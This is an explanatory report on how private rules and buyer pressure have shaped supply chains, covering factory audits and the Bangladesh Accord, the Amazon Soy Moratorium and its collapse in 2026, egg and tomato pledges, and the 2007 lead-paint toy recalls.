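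Managers who know the date of an audit can unlock the factory's exits and send under-age workers home for the day. They can also keep two sets of time cards, one real and one for the auditor, and coach workers on what to say. The auditor may work for a firm that the factory pays. Some of the sewing may also happen at other sites. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020), in *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, cite an estimate that 54 percent of Bangladesh's garment factories in 2015 were unregistered and got their work indirectly.

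The worst failures involved factories that had recently passed inspection. In August 2012 an Italian certification company approved the Ali Enterprises textile factory in Karachi under SA8000, a well-known standard for working conditions. About three weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind locked doors and barred windows.

Nike's own records give the broadest view of what audits achieve. Nike opened them to independent researchers, which few brands did, and Richard Locke, a political scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed them with Fei Qin and Alberto Brause in a 2007 paper. The records covered more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005, the years after Knight's speech. Although Nike had spent heavily on monitoring, conditions at almost 80 percent of the suppliers had stayed the same or got worse. Factories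 did better in countries with stronger rule of law, and better where Nike's own staff visited often.

Locke and other colleagues also compared two Mexican factories that made T-shirts for Nike. The factories had similar audit scores, but one paid better and let teams of workers organise much of their own work, while the other relied on rigid production lines and heavy overtime. The scores did not reflect the differences that mattered most to workers.

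An audit has more effect when failing it costs money. Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* describes research by Matthew Amengual and Greg Distelhorst on suppliers to the clothing chain Gap. They compared factories that had narrowly failed an audit with those that had narrowly passed, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. A failing grade improved compliance when Gap also threatened to reduce orders.

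Many brands undermine that threat themselves. Their compliance staff ask a factory for shorter hours while their buyers ask for lower prices and faster delivery. A manager who can't satisfy both will usually satisfy the buyers, who decide whether the factory gets another order.

### Rana Plaza and the Accord

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Five garment factories operated there, although the building had a permit only for commercial use and its owner had enlarged it illegally. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered people back to work. Auditors had inspected at least two of the factories for foreign buyers, but their audits did not cover whether the building was structurally sound.

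Labour groups had been asking brands for a binding safety agreement since 2011, with little success. Within weeks of the collapse, dozens of mostly European brands signed one with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. They called it the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It differed from a code of conduct in several ways:

- Unions could take a brand that broke its promises to binding arbitration, in which an outside panel decides the dispute. A court in the brand's home country could enforce the decision.
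- Independent engineers inspected the factories, and the Accord published their reports with each factory's name.
- Brands had to make sure that suppliers could afford the repairs, whether through loans, better prices or direct payments.
- Brands had to stop buying from any factory that refused to carry out repairs.

In 2016 the unions used the arbitration clause to bring cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They argued that the brands had not pressed suppliers hard enough to make repairs or helped them pay for the work. The panel kept the brands' names secret. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs. No brand has ever faced such a demand for violating its own code of conduct.

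In practice, the duty to help pay was the weakest part. According to Bossavie and colleagues, the factories paid for most of the repairs, under pressure from buyers who were also pushing prices down. Some factories raised workers' production targets to cover the cost, and others closed. Garrett Brown, who coordinated a network of workplace safety specialists, had warned that "no agreement, including this one, can overcome the dominant current business model" (Common Dreams, 2013).

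Walmart and Gap refused to sign the Accord, despite a campaign to make them. They and other North American companies instead set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Like the Accord, it inspected factories, trained workers and published results, but companies ran it, no union could take a member to arbitration, and its members made weaker commitments to pay for repairs. The American forest industry had made a similar choice when it wrote its own forestry standard. The Alliance still gave brands outside the Accord a programme with real engineers, and its members included some of the world's largest retailers. It closed at the end of 2018 as planned.

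### What improved in Bangladesh

Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, used government labour surveys from 2003 to 2016 to estimate how workers fared after the collapse. Their "triple difference" method adds another comparison to the method used in Indonesia. They compared garment workers with other workers, before and after the collapse, in districts that make nearly all of the garment exports and in other districts. Comparing garment workers only with workers in other industries would be unreliable in a country so dependent on clothing.

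Working conditions for garment workers improved by 0.80 standard deviations. If conditions follow a bell curve, that would move the median worker to about the 79th percentile. Wages rose by about 10 percent, though economists might have expected them to fall because employers can pay for better conditions by lowering wages.

The result does not separate the Accord's effect from that of other changes. The government raised the lowest monthly wage in the industry from 3,000 to 5,300 taka late in 2013, the Alliance was working in hundreds of factories, and retailers had become wary of subcontractors. The study also did not measure whether buildings were safe. Its index of conditions covered sick leave, maternity leave, written contracts, injuries, hazards and harassment, according to a summary of the research, *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector?*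 (Nagashima, 2024).

The finding on wages is also less secure than the one on conditions. In their 2020 draft, the same economists compared garment workers with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other industries. Conditions also improved in that comparison, by 0.45 standard deviations. But women's wages rose 20 percent at first and by 2016 had fallen 25 percent behind those of the comparison group. The published version replaces that estimate, though such a large difference between the results of two reasonable methods is a reason for caution.

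In 2017 and 2018, Laura Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, ran an experiment with the Alliance's 29 buyers and 84 of their supplier factories, which employed nearly 92,000 people (Boudreau 2024). Bangladeshi law required each factory to have a safety committee of workers and managers, but the state barely enforced it. The Alliance enforced the law at a random half of the factories for six months, through training, mandatory reports and visits, and began enforcing it at the other half later.

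Compliance with the law rose by 0.22 standard deviations, and a measure of physical safety rose by 0.16. In factories with available clinic records, 15 to 16 percent fewer workers visited the clinic. Wages, jobs and productivity did not fall. Factories recorded slightly more minor injuries, probably because stronger committees encouraged people to report them, so a rise in recorded accidents can be a good sign. Almost all of the gains came in better-managed factories. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied.

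These effects are small, but they are the gains from one extra programme, because the Alliance was already inspecting factories in both halves of the experiment. The Alliance helped fund the research but had no power to block or review the paper.

The changes that helped workers who kept their jobs might also have caused others to lose theirs. Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023), in *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, used a synthetic control to estimate that by 2016 Bangladesh had a third fewer garment factories and about 28 percent fewer garment jobs than it would have had without the reaction to the disaster. Bossavie and colleagues saw no noticeable drop in total garment employment in the industry's own figures, although many factories left the register. Both findings can be right, because garment employment had grown by more than 15 percent a year since the early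 1980s and so could fall far short of its expected path without shrinking much. Some of the missing factories were presumably too dangerous for anyone to work in.

### Were the codes only public relations?

Critics on the left argue that codes let brands improve their image without paying to improve their factories, and they have a good deal of evidence. Nike's promises left out wages, the report on its Vietnamese contractor became public only through a leak, and its own audits found little progress. Clean Clothes Campaign's *We are not machines* (2002) reported that poverty and fear still dominated the lives of Indonesians who made shoes for Nike and Adidas, four years after Knight's speech. In California, the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike, accusing it of making false statements about its factories. Nike argued that free speech law protected its statements, and settled in 2003 for $1.5 million.

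Critics who favour free markets object to the campaigns themselves. Mahmood and Powell collected 62 press reports of pay in sweatshops between 2011 and 2019. Assuming a 60-hour week, they found that average earnings were above the World Bank's poverty line of $6.85 a day in every country except Bangladesh and India. Someone who loses such a job because of a campaign may end up in worse-paid farm work.

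Wages and conditions did improve, which is the usual reply to the first group. But the Indonesian wage gains came between 1990 and 1996, before Knight's speech and before Nike had built most of its auditing system. They are evidence that public pressure on a famous brand can raise pay, but they give little support to the codes that followed. The improvements in Bangladesh came after brands accepted inspections by engineers and the government raised the minimum wage. The critics are largely right about codes, but the campaigns did achieve something.

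Free-market critics make the stronger argument about how minimum wages affect jobs, and a plausible one about jobs in Bangladesh. Any job losses still have to be weighed against the collapse of a factory building there that killed more than 1,100 people.

### Codes and the Accord against the four tests

| Test | Codes and private audits | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Did a practice change? | Sometimes, mostly where a bad grade threatened orders | Yes. Factories repaired wiring, exits and structures |
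| Could outsiders check it? | Rarely. Most audit reports are private | Yes. Inspection reports are public |
| Did the change last? | The codes did. Conditions often did not improve | Yes, for 13 years so far, with repeated renewals |
| Did competitors follow? | Nearly all large brands, because a code is cheap to copy | Many did, but some large ones refused |

Nike did best on the second test in 2005, when it published the names and addresses of its suppliers' factories. Other brands later did the same. The list let unions and journalists visit the factories, but it did not include what Nike's auditors had found there.

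The Accord's signatories renewed it in 2018, 2021 and 2023. The 2023 agreement runs for three years and then extends automatically for three more, according to the International Accord (2023), as the organisation is now called. In Bangladesh, the government had wanted the foreign-run programme to leave, and in 2020 the work passed to the RMG Sustainability Council, which includes factory owners as well as brands and unions. Giving owners a share of control made the system easier for the country to accept, but it also gave them a say in the inspections of their own factories.

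By September 2026 the International Accord had a record 300 signatories. By its own count, they buy from over 2,000 factories with more than 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan. The renewed agreement for Pakistan took effect on 1 January 2026. IndustriALL reported that more than 100 brands had re-signed and that four, including Hugo Boss and the Polish clothing group LPP, did not intend to.

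Factories in Bangladesh are still dangerous. In September 2026 a gas cylinder explosion at Pretty Composite Textiles killed at least nine people (Singsit, 2026, *Textile factory explosion kills nine in Bangladesh*). State inspectors have become more active. In July they stopped production at three garment factories over building safety (Singsit, 2026, *DIFE halts production at three garment factories over safety concerns*). Clean Clothes Campaign's *Brands commit to new six year safety programme* credits the Accord with drastically reducing factory accidents, but the group campaigned for the agreement and is not a neutral source.

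The Accord covers health and safety and does not directly address pay. In November 2026, after protests over the minimum wage in Bangladesh, Clean Clothes Campaign was again asking brands to back the workers, as Lawler (2026) reported in *Fashion brands urged to back Bangladesh workers*. A signatory also needs to join the programme for only one country, so a brand that signs for Bangladesh can still buy shirts from factories in other countries where the Accord sends no engineers.

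## Why did a food pact that worked for years collapse?

The Amazon Soy Moratorium was an agreement among grain traders not to buy soybeans grown on newly cleared rainforest land. It started in 2006 and ran for almost 20 years, and its members bought about 90 percent of the soy grown in the Amazon. In January 2026 most of the big traders began to leave, even though their European customers had asked them to stay. They left because a Brazilian state had passed a law that made membership expensive.

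### From fast food to grain traders

Shoppers in Europe rarely buy soybeans, but they eat a lot of chicken raised on soy meal. In April 2006 the environmental group Greenpeace published *Eating up the Amazon*, which traced soy from cleared forest through animal feed to the meat sold by supermarkets and fast-food chains. Greenpeace linked three American commodity traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to millions of hectares of deforestation. Few shoppers had heard of these companies, so Greenpeace campaigned against their better-known customers. Greenpeace's *The Amazon soya moratorium* describes worldwide protests that concentrated on McDonald's, a major buyer of Cargill's Brazilian soy.

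Cargill replied in May that soy took up little of the Amazon's land and that Greenpeace's own campaign against genetically modified soy had increased soy growing in Brazil, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. But McDonald's quickly agreed to take Amazon soy out of its chicken feed, then joined other British retailers in pressing the traders, according to a campaigner writing in the Mail & Guardian. In July, about three months after the report, the associations representing Brazil's soy processors and grain exporters announced a two-year ban on soy from newly cleared land.

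Rainforest Action Network had needed years to move Boise Cascade. The soy traders moved faster, partly because the companies had to give up little. McDonald's could change what its chickens ate without changing its menu, and the traders could keep buying as much soy as before because farmers had plenty of land that was already cleared. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that there were 97,000 to 150,000 square kilometres of it. The members renewed the ban every year or two until 2016, when they made it indefinite.

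### How the rule worked

The first version covered land cleared after 24 July 2006. The members later moved the date to 22 July 2008 to match Brazil's Forest Code, the national law on clearing private land. Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, describe the yearly routine:

1. A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies commissioned maps of where farmers had planted soy.
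2. In every municipality with a sizeable soy crop, usually more than 5,000 hectares, the group compared new soy fields with the government's satellite record of deforestation.
3. It used a public land registry, in which owners enter the boundaries of their properties, and visits to the fields to find out whose soy stood on newly cleared land.
4. It listed the farms in breach, and traders had to check the list before they bought.

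Traders had to cut off farms on the list, and independent auditors reviewed their supplier lists each year. Rausch reports in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* that the monitored area was equivalent to 98 percent of soy production area in the 2018/19 season. Farmers could not hide cleared forest from satellites the way a garment factory can hide problems before an auditor's visit.

The pact's penalty was also permanent. Under the Forest Code, a landowner who clears too much can later correct the violation and carry on, but under the pact a field cleared after July 2008 stayed off limits. This lowered the value of cleared land to speculators who hoped to sell it to soy farmers. By the time of the 2020 study, the working group had identified only 643 square kilometres of soy in breach, 1.4 percent of all soy in the Amazon.

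One weakness of the pact was that traders bought some soy through middlemen. *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* reports that by 2018 farmers had planted 882 square kilometres of soy on land cleared after the pact's cut-off date. Farmers could still sell this soy to traders through middlemen, and fewer than half of the traders wrote the pact's rule into their contracts with these middlemen.

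### How much forest did it save?

Defenders of the pact often quote figures from the Brazilian conservation group Imaflora, reported in the Associated Press' *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*. Between 2009 and 2022, deforestation fell by 69 percent in the municipalities that the pact monitored, while the Amazon's soy area grew by 344 percent, mostly on old cattle pasture. But the Brazilian government was also creating reserves, raising penalties and cutting off farm credit to people who broke forest law. Clearing had been falling since 2004, two years before the pact began.

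Heilmayr and colleagues tried to separate the pact's effect from other influences. They took the triple-difference method that economists used to study Bangladesh's garment workers and applied it to 279,360 forested points spread evenly across a map. Satellite data showed whether and when each point lost its trees between 2002 and 2016. The pact applied in the Amazon rainforest but not in the Cerrado, the neighboring savanna. The boundary between them cuts through states and municipalities, so places on either side often had the same government and policies.

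On land suited to soy, the yearly rate of clearing in the Amazon fell from 3.2 percent before the pact to 1.1 percent after it. In the neighbouring Cerrado it fell from 2.7 to about 1.3 percent, a drop about 0.7 percentage points smaller. On land where soy grows badly, which the pact should hardly have affected, the researchers found almost no such gap. Using all three comparisons, they estimate that the pact cut the yearly rate by 0.66 points. That is 35 percent less clearing than they would have expected without it, or 18,000 square kilometres of forest in ten years, with a margin of error of 9,000 either way.

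The pact accounted for about a quarter of the total fall in clearing on soy land, and even that required the state's help. Where the working group did not monitor and farmers had not entered their land in the public registry, the pact had no detectable effect. Where the group monitored and farmers had registered, the yearly clearing rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. Registration without the threat of losing buyers also had no measurable effect.

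Other researchers give the pact less credit. Dan Nepstad, who led a 2014 study of the decline, told Mongabay (*Amazon soy moratorium*, 2017) that the pact was responsible for perhaps 5 to 10 percent of it. He thought the stock of cleared land and more productive cattle ranching had mattered more. His estimate covers the whole decline and Heilmayr and colleagues' covers only land suited to soy, so the two differ less than they appear to. According to Barros's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026), the national soy farmers' association, Aprosoja Brasil, relies on a study that found no reduction, which academics and environmentalists dispute.

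The pact might also have led farmers to clear land elsewhere. If it had pushed them into the Cerrado, clearing there should have risen most near the Amazon boundary. Heilmayr and colleagues found no such pattern, though they could not rule out effects farther away. In *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022) simulated world farm trade, a method that can capture effects at any distance. In their simulation, the pact saved 4,090 square kilometres of Amazon forest from 2011 to 2016, but extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil offset 53 percent of that gain. Much of the extra clearing happened inside the Amazon, in places where the pact's members bought too little of the soy to control it.

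The Cerrado never had a pact of its own. Individual companies made pledges there, but more than half of the forest suitable for soy lay outside them, according to a summary by TABLE, a research platform on food systems. The Cerrado lost about 5,517 square kilometres of native vegetation in 2026. *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026), from Brazil's space research institute, INPE, puts the Amazon's loss at 3,335 square kilometres. The gap doesn't prove that clearing moved from the Amazon to the Cerrado, because the Forest Code also lets landowners clear a much larger share of their land in the Cerrado.

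### What the farmers objected to

Brazil's Forest Code requires landowners in the Amazon to keep forest on 80 percent of their property and lets them clear the rest. The pact allowed no new clearing, so the companies that bought nine-tenths of the Amazon's soy would refuse a crop grown on newly cleared land even if the clearing was legal. Lucas Beber, president of the soy producers' association in the state of Mato Grosso, told the Associated Press that the agreement overruled legislation and singled out soy farmers. He said it served European buyers, who now take less than 14 percent of Brazil's soy exports.

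Aprosoja Brasil said farmers had lost productive rights "to a private restriction with no legal basis and no compensation" (Bouças, 2026, *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation*). One lawsuit in Mato Grosso seeks more than 1 billion reais for losses the plaintiffs blame on the pact.

The objection is strongest when it concerns who made the rule. Traders could choose whether to join the pact, but a farmer whose usual buyers had all signed it had little choice. Traders, environmental organisations and government agencies ran the working group, with no farmers among them. Brazil's Congress had debated how much forest a landowner must keep, and a group of companies then set a stricter limit after a campaign aimed at hamburger customers abroad. Campaigners who welcome private rules where the law is weak should expect the same complaint wherever the law is less strict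 than they would like.

The claim that the pact cost soy farmers a lot of money is weaker. Rausch and colleagues calculate that the Amazon's existing soy farms have only about 600 square kilometres of forest left that they could legally clear, equal to less than 1 percent of the region's soy area. Those farms could expand soy by nearly 20 percent on land they had already cleared. Farmers in the pact's area also received about the same prices as farmers in nearby areas outside it. Some of the researchers work for WWF and Greenpeace, which belonged to the working group, and WWF helped pay for the study.

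Their figures also partly support the landowners, showing 91,000 square kilometres of privately owned forest that suits soy and that owners could legally clear. Hardly any of it is on existing soy farms, so the cost of the pact probably fell on ranchers and investors who hoped to convert or sell forest.

### How the law took the pact apart

In 2024 Mato Grosso, which grows more soy than any other Brazilian state, passed a law that denied tax incentives and public land to farm businesses that avoided buying crops from recently cleared land. Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão have passed similar laws. Mato Grosso's lawyers told the STF, Brazil's Supreme Court, that the law left every company free to join the pact and that the state had only decided whom to subsidise. But Beber cited estimates by the state that its tax breaks were worth some 4 billion reais, or $743.5 million, to the pact's members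 each year.

The Communist Party of Brazil challenged the law in the Supreme Court, and on 26 December 2024 Justice Flávio Dino suspended it. Four months later, according to another justice's written vote (Fachin, 2025), Dino partly reversed that order and let a central article take effect on 1 January 2026. This gave the companies eight months to choose between the pact and the tax breaks.

Meanwhile, in August 2025, Brazil's antitrust agency, CADE, ordered the traders to suspend the pact while it investigated them as a suspected cartel. A federal court lifted the order a week later, and in September the agency's council voted 4 to 2 to delay the suspension until 1 January 2026. According to a speaker at a hearing recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026), the agency reasoned that the traders had imposed common buying conditions and shut some suppliers out. In November Dino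 froze all proceedings about the pact, including the agency's, until the Supreme Court could rule.

At the start of the new year, the cartel case was on hold but the tax law was not. On 5 January the governor of Mato Grosso announced that the traders' association, Abiove, and major members were leaving the pact. Abiove's members include Cargill, Bunge, ADM, Cofco and Louis Dreyfus. Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* (2026) noted that about two-thirds of the participating companies were no longer listed on the pact's website that day. Most traders ended their commitments within the first months of the year.

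In the terms of Baron and Diermeier's model, compliance had become much more expensive while the threatened harm had shrunk. In 2006 the traders gave up little by joining, and famous customers were pressing them to join. In 2026 staying would have put subsidies worth hundreds of millions of dollars at risk, and the customers threatened little. A group that represents supermarkets including Tesco and Sainsbury's had urged the traders in September to keep their commitments, and said its members would assess each company individually. After the traders left, the British Retail Consortium, which also represents McDonald's, expressed disappointment but gave no details of what its members would do, according to Air Freight News' *Global grain traders' green pledges face skepticism*. Later in January, Tesco, Sainsbury's and Asda warned the traders that the breakdown would damage consumer confidence,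 as The Guardian's *Leading European retailers send open letter to the major traders of soy* (2026) reported.

Glenn Hurowitz, who runs the environmental group Mighty Earth, doubted that retailers would achieve anything unless they bought less from the companies that had left. "Cargill and Bunge understand dollars and cents," he said. European buyers also had less influence than before. Villoria and colleagues show that the European Union's share of Brazil's soy exports fell from 18 percent in 2011 to 9 percent in 2017, while China's rose from 68 to 82 percent.

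After trying conciliation and holding a hearing in April, the Supreme Court ruled on 12 August 2026. *STF valida moratória da soja* (Macia, 2026) reports that the justices found the pact constitutional and ended the court and antitrust cases against it. But they also upheld the parts of the Mato Grosso and Rondônia laws that limit tax breaks and land grants. Dino, who wrote the winning opinion, reasoned that companies may buy soy from whomever they like, but the government need not reward them for it. Justice Edson Fachin, the court's president, objected that a state should not use taxes to punish companies that protect more than the law requires. Three other justices wanted the antitrust agency to decide whether the pact was valid.

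The traders may therefore revive the pact, and states may penalize them for it. Sá Pessoa (2026) noted in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws* that Abiove welcomed the ruling but spoke of the pact in the past tense. Mato Grosso's producers promised to fight any agreement that restores the pact's restrictions.

Withdrawing a subsidy was enough to end the pact, without a ban or a binding law to replace it. The antitrust case exposed a further problem. The pact worked because nearly all the buyers joined and used one list, but this also made it look like a cartel. Traders who set their own rules run less legal risk, but a farmer they turn away can sell to another trader. The Bangladesh Accord also depends on competing companies refusing the same suppliers, and advertisers in the United States have faced similar antitrust accusations.

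Foreign governments can instead push for forest protection. In June 2026 the US trade representative cited Mato Grosso's law among the reasons for a 25 percent tariff on Brazil, arguing that pressure against voluntary forest rules gave Brazilian farmers an unfair advantage. The European Union also plans to bar imports linked to deforestation after 2020, though it has weakened and delayed that law.

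### After the traders left

Rausch and colleagues projected the earlier estimate of the pact's effect forward and forecast that the end of the pact will cause 14,000 square kilometres of extra deforestation over ten years, give or take 6,700. The Amazon Environmental Research Institute estimated in an early study that deforestation could rise by up to 30 percent by 2045. André Lima, the environment ministry's head of deforestation control, questioned that figure because he did not know whether it accounted for companies' own commitments and foreign import laws.

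So far clearing in the Amazon has fallen, by 41.8 percent in the year to July 2026 compared with the year before, according to INPE's *Brasil alcança menores taxas de desmatamento da série histórica*. *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon falls to its lowest year on record* (Ritchie 2026) shows from official data that the Amazon lost less forest that year than in any other since records began in 1988. Aprosoja cites the decline as evidence against the forecast. The decline does count against any prediction of a sudden surge, but the pact was still in force for the first five months of that year. The forecast also compares the future with a world in which the pact survives, so clearing can fall and still be higher than it would have been. Ritchie credits President Lula's government with the decline, and the forecast will get a harder test if a later government enforces forest law less strictly.

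The traders still have their own pledges, which accept land cleared up to a cut-off date between 2020 and 2025, depending on the company. No shared system lets outsiders compare these pledges. Cofco says an auditor has verified that 99 percent of the soybeans it buys in Brazil are deforestation-free. The pact's single list would have let campaigners check that claim for every member at once. Rausch and colleagues also point out that when the cut-off date moves, someone who clears forest today may expect the next revision to allow it.

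### Egg pledges without a penalty

Food companies have often made promises that required less of their competitors than the soy pact did. In 2015 and 2016, many American restaurants, manufacturers and supermarkets promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. A hen in a standard cage has less floor space than a sheet of office paper, and animal welfare groups had photographs showing this. McDonald's announced in September 2015 that it would switch to cage-free eggs in the United States and Canada within ten years. Many competitors followed, usually with 2025 as their deadline.

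The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal welfare groups that campaigns for these promises, reported in 2025 that companies worldwide had kept about nine in ten of the pledges due by the end of 2024. This is limited evidence that reputational pressure worked, because the count gives a hotel group the same weight as a national supermarket chain and ends just before the largest group of American deadlines. McDonald's finished two years early in the United States. Kroger, one of the country's largest grocers, replaced its 2025 target with a goal of about 70 percent by 2030. Walmart had made its promise depend on supply, price and customer demand, and conceded before the deadline that it would probably fall short.

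The national flock is a better measure of the change. About 12 percent of American laying hens lived outside cages in 2016, and about 40 percent did at the end of 2024. The US Department of Agriculture had estimated that roughly 70 percent would need to be cage-free to meet every pledge.

Restaurants found the promise easier to keep than supermarkets did. Unlike someone ordering a breakfast sandwich, a supermarket shopper sees cheaper eggs beside the cage-free ones, and a store that stops selling the cheaper eggs may lose that shopper to a competitor. Bird flu made the promise harder to keep by killing tens of millions of hens and pushing up egg prices. Some states removed the competitive problem by law. Since 2022, California has required that eggs sold there come from cage-free hens, so every supermarket in the state is under the same rule.

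A company that breaks an egg pledge faces only another campaign, because it signed no contract and answers to no arbitrator. Soy traders at least had a common list to check and were audited.

### Tomato contracts with a penalty

The Fair Food Program protects farm workers, mainly tomato pickers in Florida, where federal prosecutors had brought a series of forced labour cases. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a pickers' organisation, built it through market campaigns, starting with a boycott of Taco Bell in 2001. Taco Bell's owner agreed in 2005 to pay a penny more per pound of tomatoes, and McDonald's and Burger King followed. Florida's growers resisted until 2010. The programme has covered about 90 percent of the state's tomato industry since the following season.

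Each buyer signs a legally binding contract with the coalition to pay the extra money, which growers pass on in workers' pay, and to stop buying tomatoes from any grower the programme suspends. Workers learn their rights on paid time and can phone a complaint line at any hour. A separate body, the Fair Food Standards Council, investigates complaints and inspects farms, where it aims to interview at least half of the workers. Pickers, unlike visiting auditors, see the fields every day and have a direct interest in reporting what goes wrong.

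Workers have made thousands of complaints through the line. By 2025 fourteen large buyers had signed, including Walmart, Whole Foods and Subway, so a suspended grower loses a good part of its market at once. The soy pact used the same threat, but here each food company makes its promise in a contract with the workers' organisation and can't simply withdraw by writing to a governor. No state has offered these companies hundreds of millions of dollars in tax breaks to leave. They may also be less open to a cartel charge, since they don't make the agreement with one another.

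The programme benefited from a gap in federal labour law, which excludes farm workers. They have no federal right to form a union, but they are also exempt from the law's ban on boycotting an employer's customers, which would have stopped most other unions from running the Taco Bell campaign. But the programme covers only what its participating buyers purchase. Wendy's has refused to join despite a boycott that began in 2016, and a grower that the programme suspends can still sell to companies that never signed.

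## What happened after lead paint was found in famous toys in 2007?

In the clothing and food campaigns, shoppers heard about harm to workers and forests. In the summer of 2007 American parents learned that their own children's toys might be harmful. On 13 June the toy company RC2 recalled 1.5 million Thomas the Tank Engine wooden trains and accessories because their paint contained too much lead, which damages young children's brains. Mattel, the largest American toy maker, recalled 967,000 Fisher-Price toys on 2 August, including Dora the Explorer and Sesame Street figures. It announced two more rounds of recalls on 14 August and 4 September, the last covering 675,000 Barbie accessories.

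By early September Mattel had recalled more than 21 million toys worldwide, according to the Honolulu Advertiser. Most were recalled for small, strong magnets rather than lead paint. If a child swallows two of the magnets, they can pull together and pierce the bowel. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission later put the number of Mattel and Fisher-Price toys with illegal paint at up to 2 million, in *Mattel, Fisher-Price to Pay $2.3 Million Civil Penalty* (2009).

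### How the paint got past Mattel

Mattel had a reputation for being careful. A leaked diplomatic cable, U.S. Consulate Guangzhou's *Mattel in China* (2007), notes that a week before the first recall, the New York Times had held the company up as the toy industry's "gold standard" in China. Mattel's chief executive, Robert Eckert, told the U.S. House of Representatives that contractors had to buy paint from approved suppliers, which tested their pigments and issued certificates, or send each shipment to an approved laboratory. He said Mattel's auditors looked at the records about once a month, and a sample of every new toy had to pass a lead test before the first shipment.

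On 19 April a Chinese contractor called Lee Der received paint whose yellow pigment contained lead. It used the paint at a plant it had never told Mattel about and did not test every batch, though its contract required it to. Mattel managers told an American envoy that a new paint supplier had given the contractor a fake test certificate. The toys had already passed their first test, and the next routine one might have been a year away. Jerry Storch, who ran the retailer Toys "R" Us, told the U.S. Senate that this was a general weakness in toy testing, because manufacturers tested the first batch of a toy and then only some later ones.

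Mattel's customer Auchan, a French retailer, discovered the problem by having an independent laboratory check toys before they left for France. On 8 June, a toy made by Lee Der failed. Mattel's staff in Asia stopped the shipment, told Lee Der to fix the paint, and were reassured when a new sample passed. Another sample failed on 3 July. Mattel then tested five of Lee Der's toys itself, and three failed.

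Mattel's senior managers learned of the lead paint on 12 July, and the company first reported it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission on 20 July, two weeks after its own laboratory had found it. Federal law requires a company to report within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule. Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, reminded senators that Mattel had already paid two penalties for reporting other hazards late.

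In every later lead recall that Eckert described to the House, a contractor had passed work to a subcontractor without telling Mattel. Most of this account comes from Mattel, which had a reason to blame its contractors. A press report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre said that some trusted contractors had switched to cheaper paint. Mattel's head of operations, Thomas Debrowski, denied that the company had pressed them to cut costs. Like the garment audits, the checks relied heavily on the contractors' own records.

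### Companies that had recalled nothing also lost sales

The economists Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, studied how parents responded. They used monthly estimates of American sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007, based on a panel of more than three million consumers. Because about half of toy sales come at Christmas, they compared the last quarter of each year. Shops had already removed the recalled toys, so any fall in sales reflects what parents thought of the toys still on the shelves.

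The table shows how the number of preschool toys sold at Christmas changed from 2006 to 2007. To allow for companies that were already growing or shrinking, the last column divides each company's Christmas sales by its first-quarter sales that year before calculating the change.

| Company | Recalls in 2007 | Change | Change, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattel | 12 | −17% | −18% |
| RC2 | 3 | −11% | −49% |
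| Hasbro | 2 | −3% | −25% |
| LeapFrog | 0 | −22% | −34% |
| VTech | 0 | +1% | −27% |
| Playmobil | 0 | −27% | −27% |
| Tomy | 0 | −60% | −74% |
| Whole market | | −13% | −24% |

Tomy did worst even though it had recalled nothing. Nine-tenths of its preschool sales were toy vehicles, the same kind of toy as RC2's trains. Playmobil didn't even make its toys in China. In a poll that October, nearly half of Americans said they would avoid Chinese toys, but the share of preschool toys from other countries did not rise.

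Freedman and colleagues then used difference-in-differences, the method applied earlier to Indonesian wages, on 203 combinations of company and toy type. Companies without recalls sold about 25 percent fewer toys than at Christmas 2005. At companies with recalls, sales of the recalled type fell about 30 percent relative to the company's other toys, but those other toys did better than the toys of companies without recalls. Large companies may have promoted their other lines, and many parents may not have known that Mattel owns Fisher-Price. Together, the estimates imply that sales of a recalled type fell by roughly a quarter, about as much as sales at companies without recalls, though this comparison is rough because the figures for companies with recalls are imprecise.

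News coverage seems to have mattered. Recalls that attracted more than 100 articles within a month were associated with clear losses, while those with fewer than 10 had no detectable effect. But all the heavily covered recalls were Mattel's, so the study cannot separate the effect of coverage from the effect of Mattel's name.

The recalls may not explain the whole decline. Book sales were flat that Christmas and video game sales rose, which is evidence against a general slump. But in a separate government survey, families with children spent more on toys and games. Some parents probably bought fewer but more expensive toys. The journal version of the study, by Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), still reports large losses at toy makers that had recalled nothing.

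Investors distinguished between toy makers with and without recalls more than shoppers did. From late May to the end of the year, shares in toy makers with recalls fell by 26 percent, while shares in those without fell by 8 percent.

### What shared blame does to a careful company

In a hypothetical market of ten equal-sized toy makers, a lead scandal costs the maker at fault $5 million in lost sales and each of the other nine $2 million, for a total of $23 million. The tests that would have prevented it cost $8 million. The maker at fault doesn't test because it would spend more on the tests than it would lose in the scandal, although testing would leave the ten companies $15 million better off in total. A rival that tests all its own toys still loses $2 million when the scandal happens.

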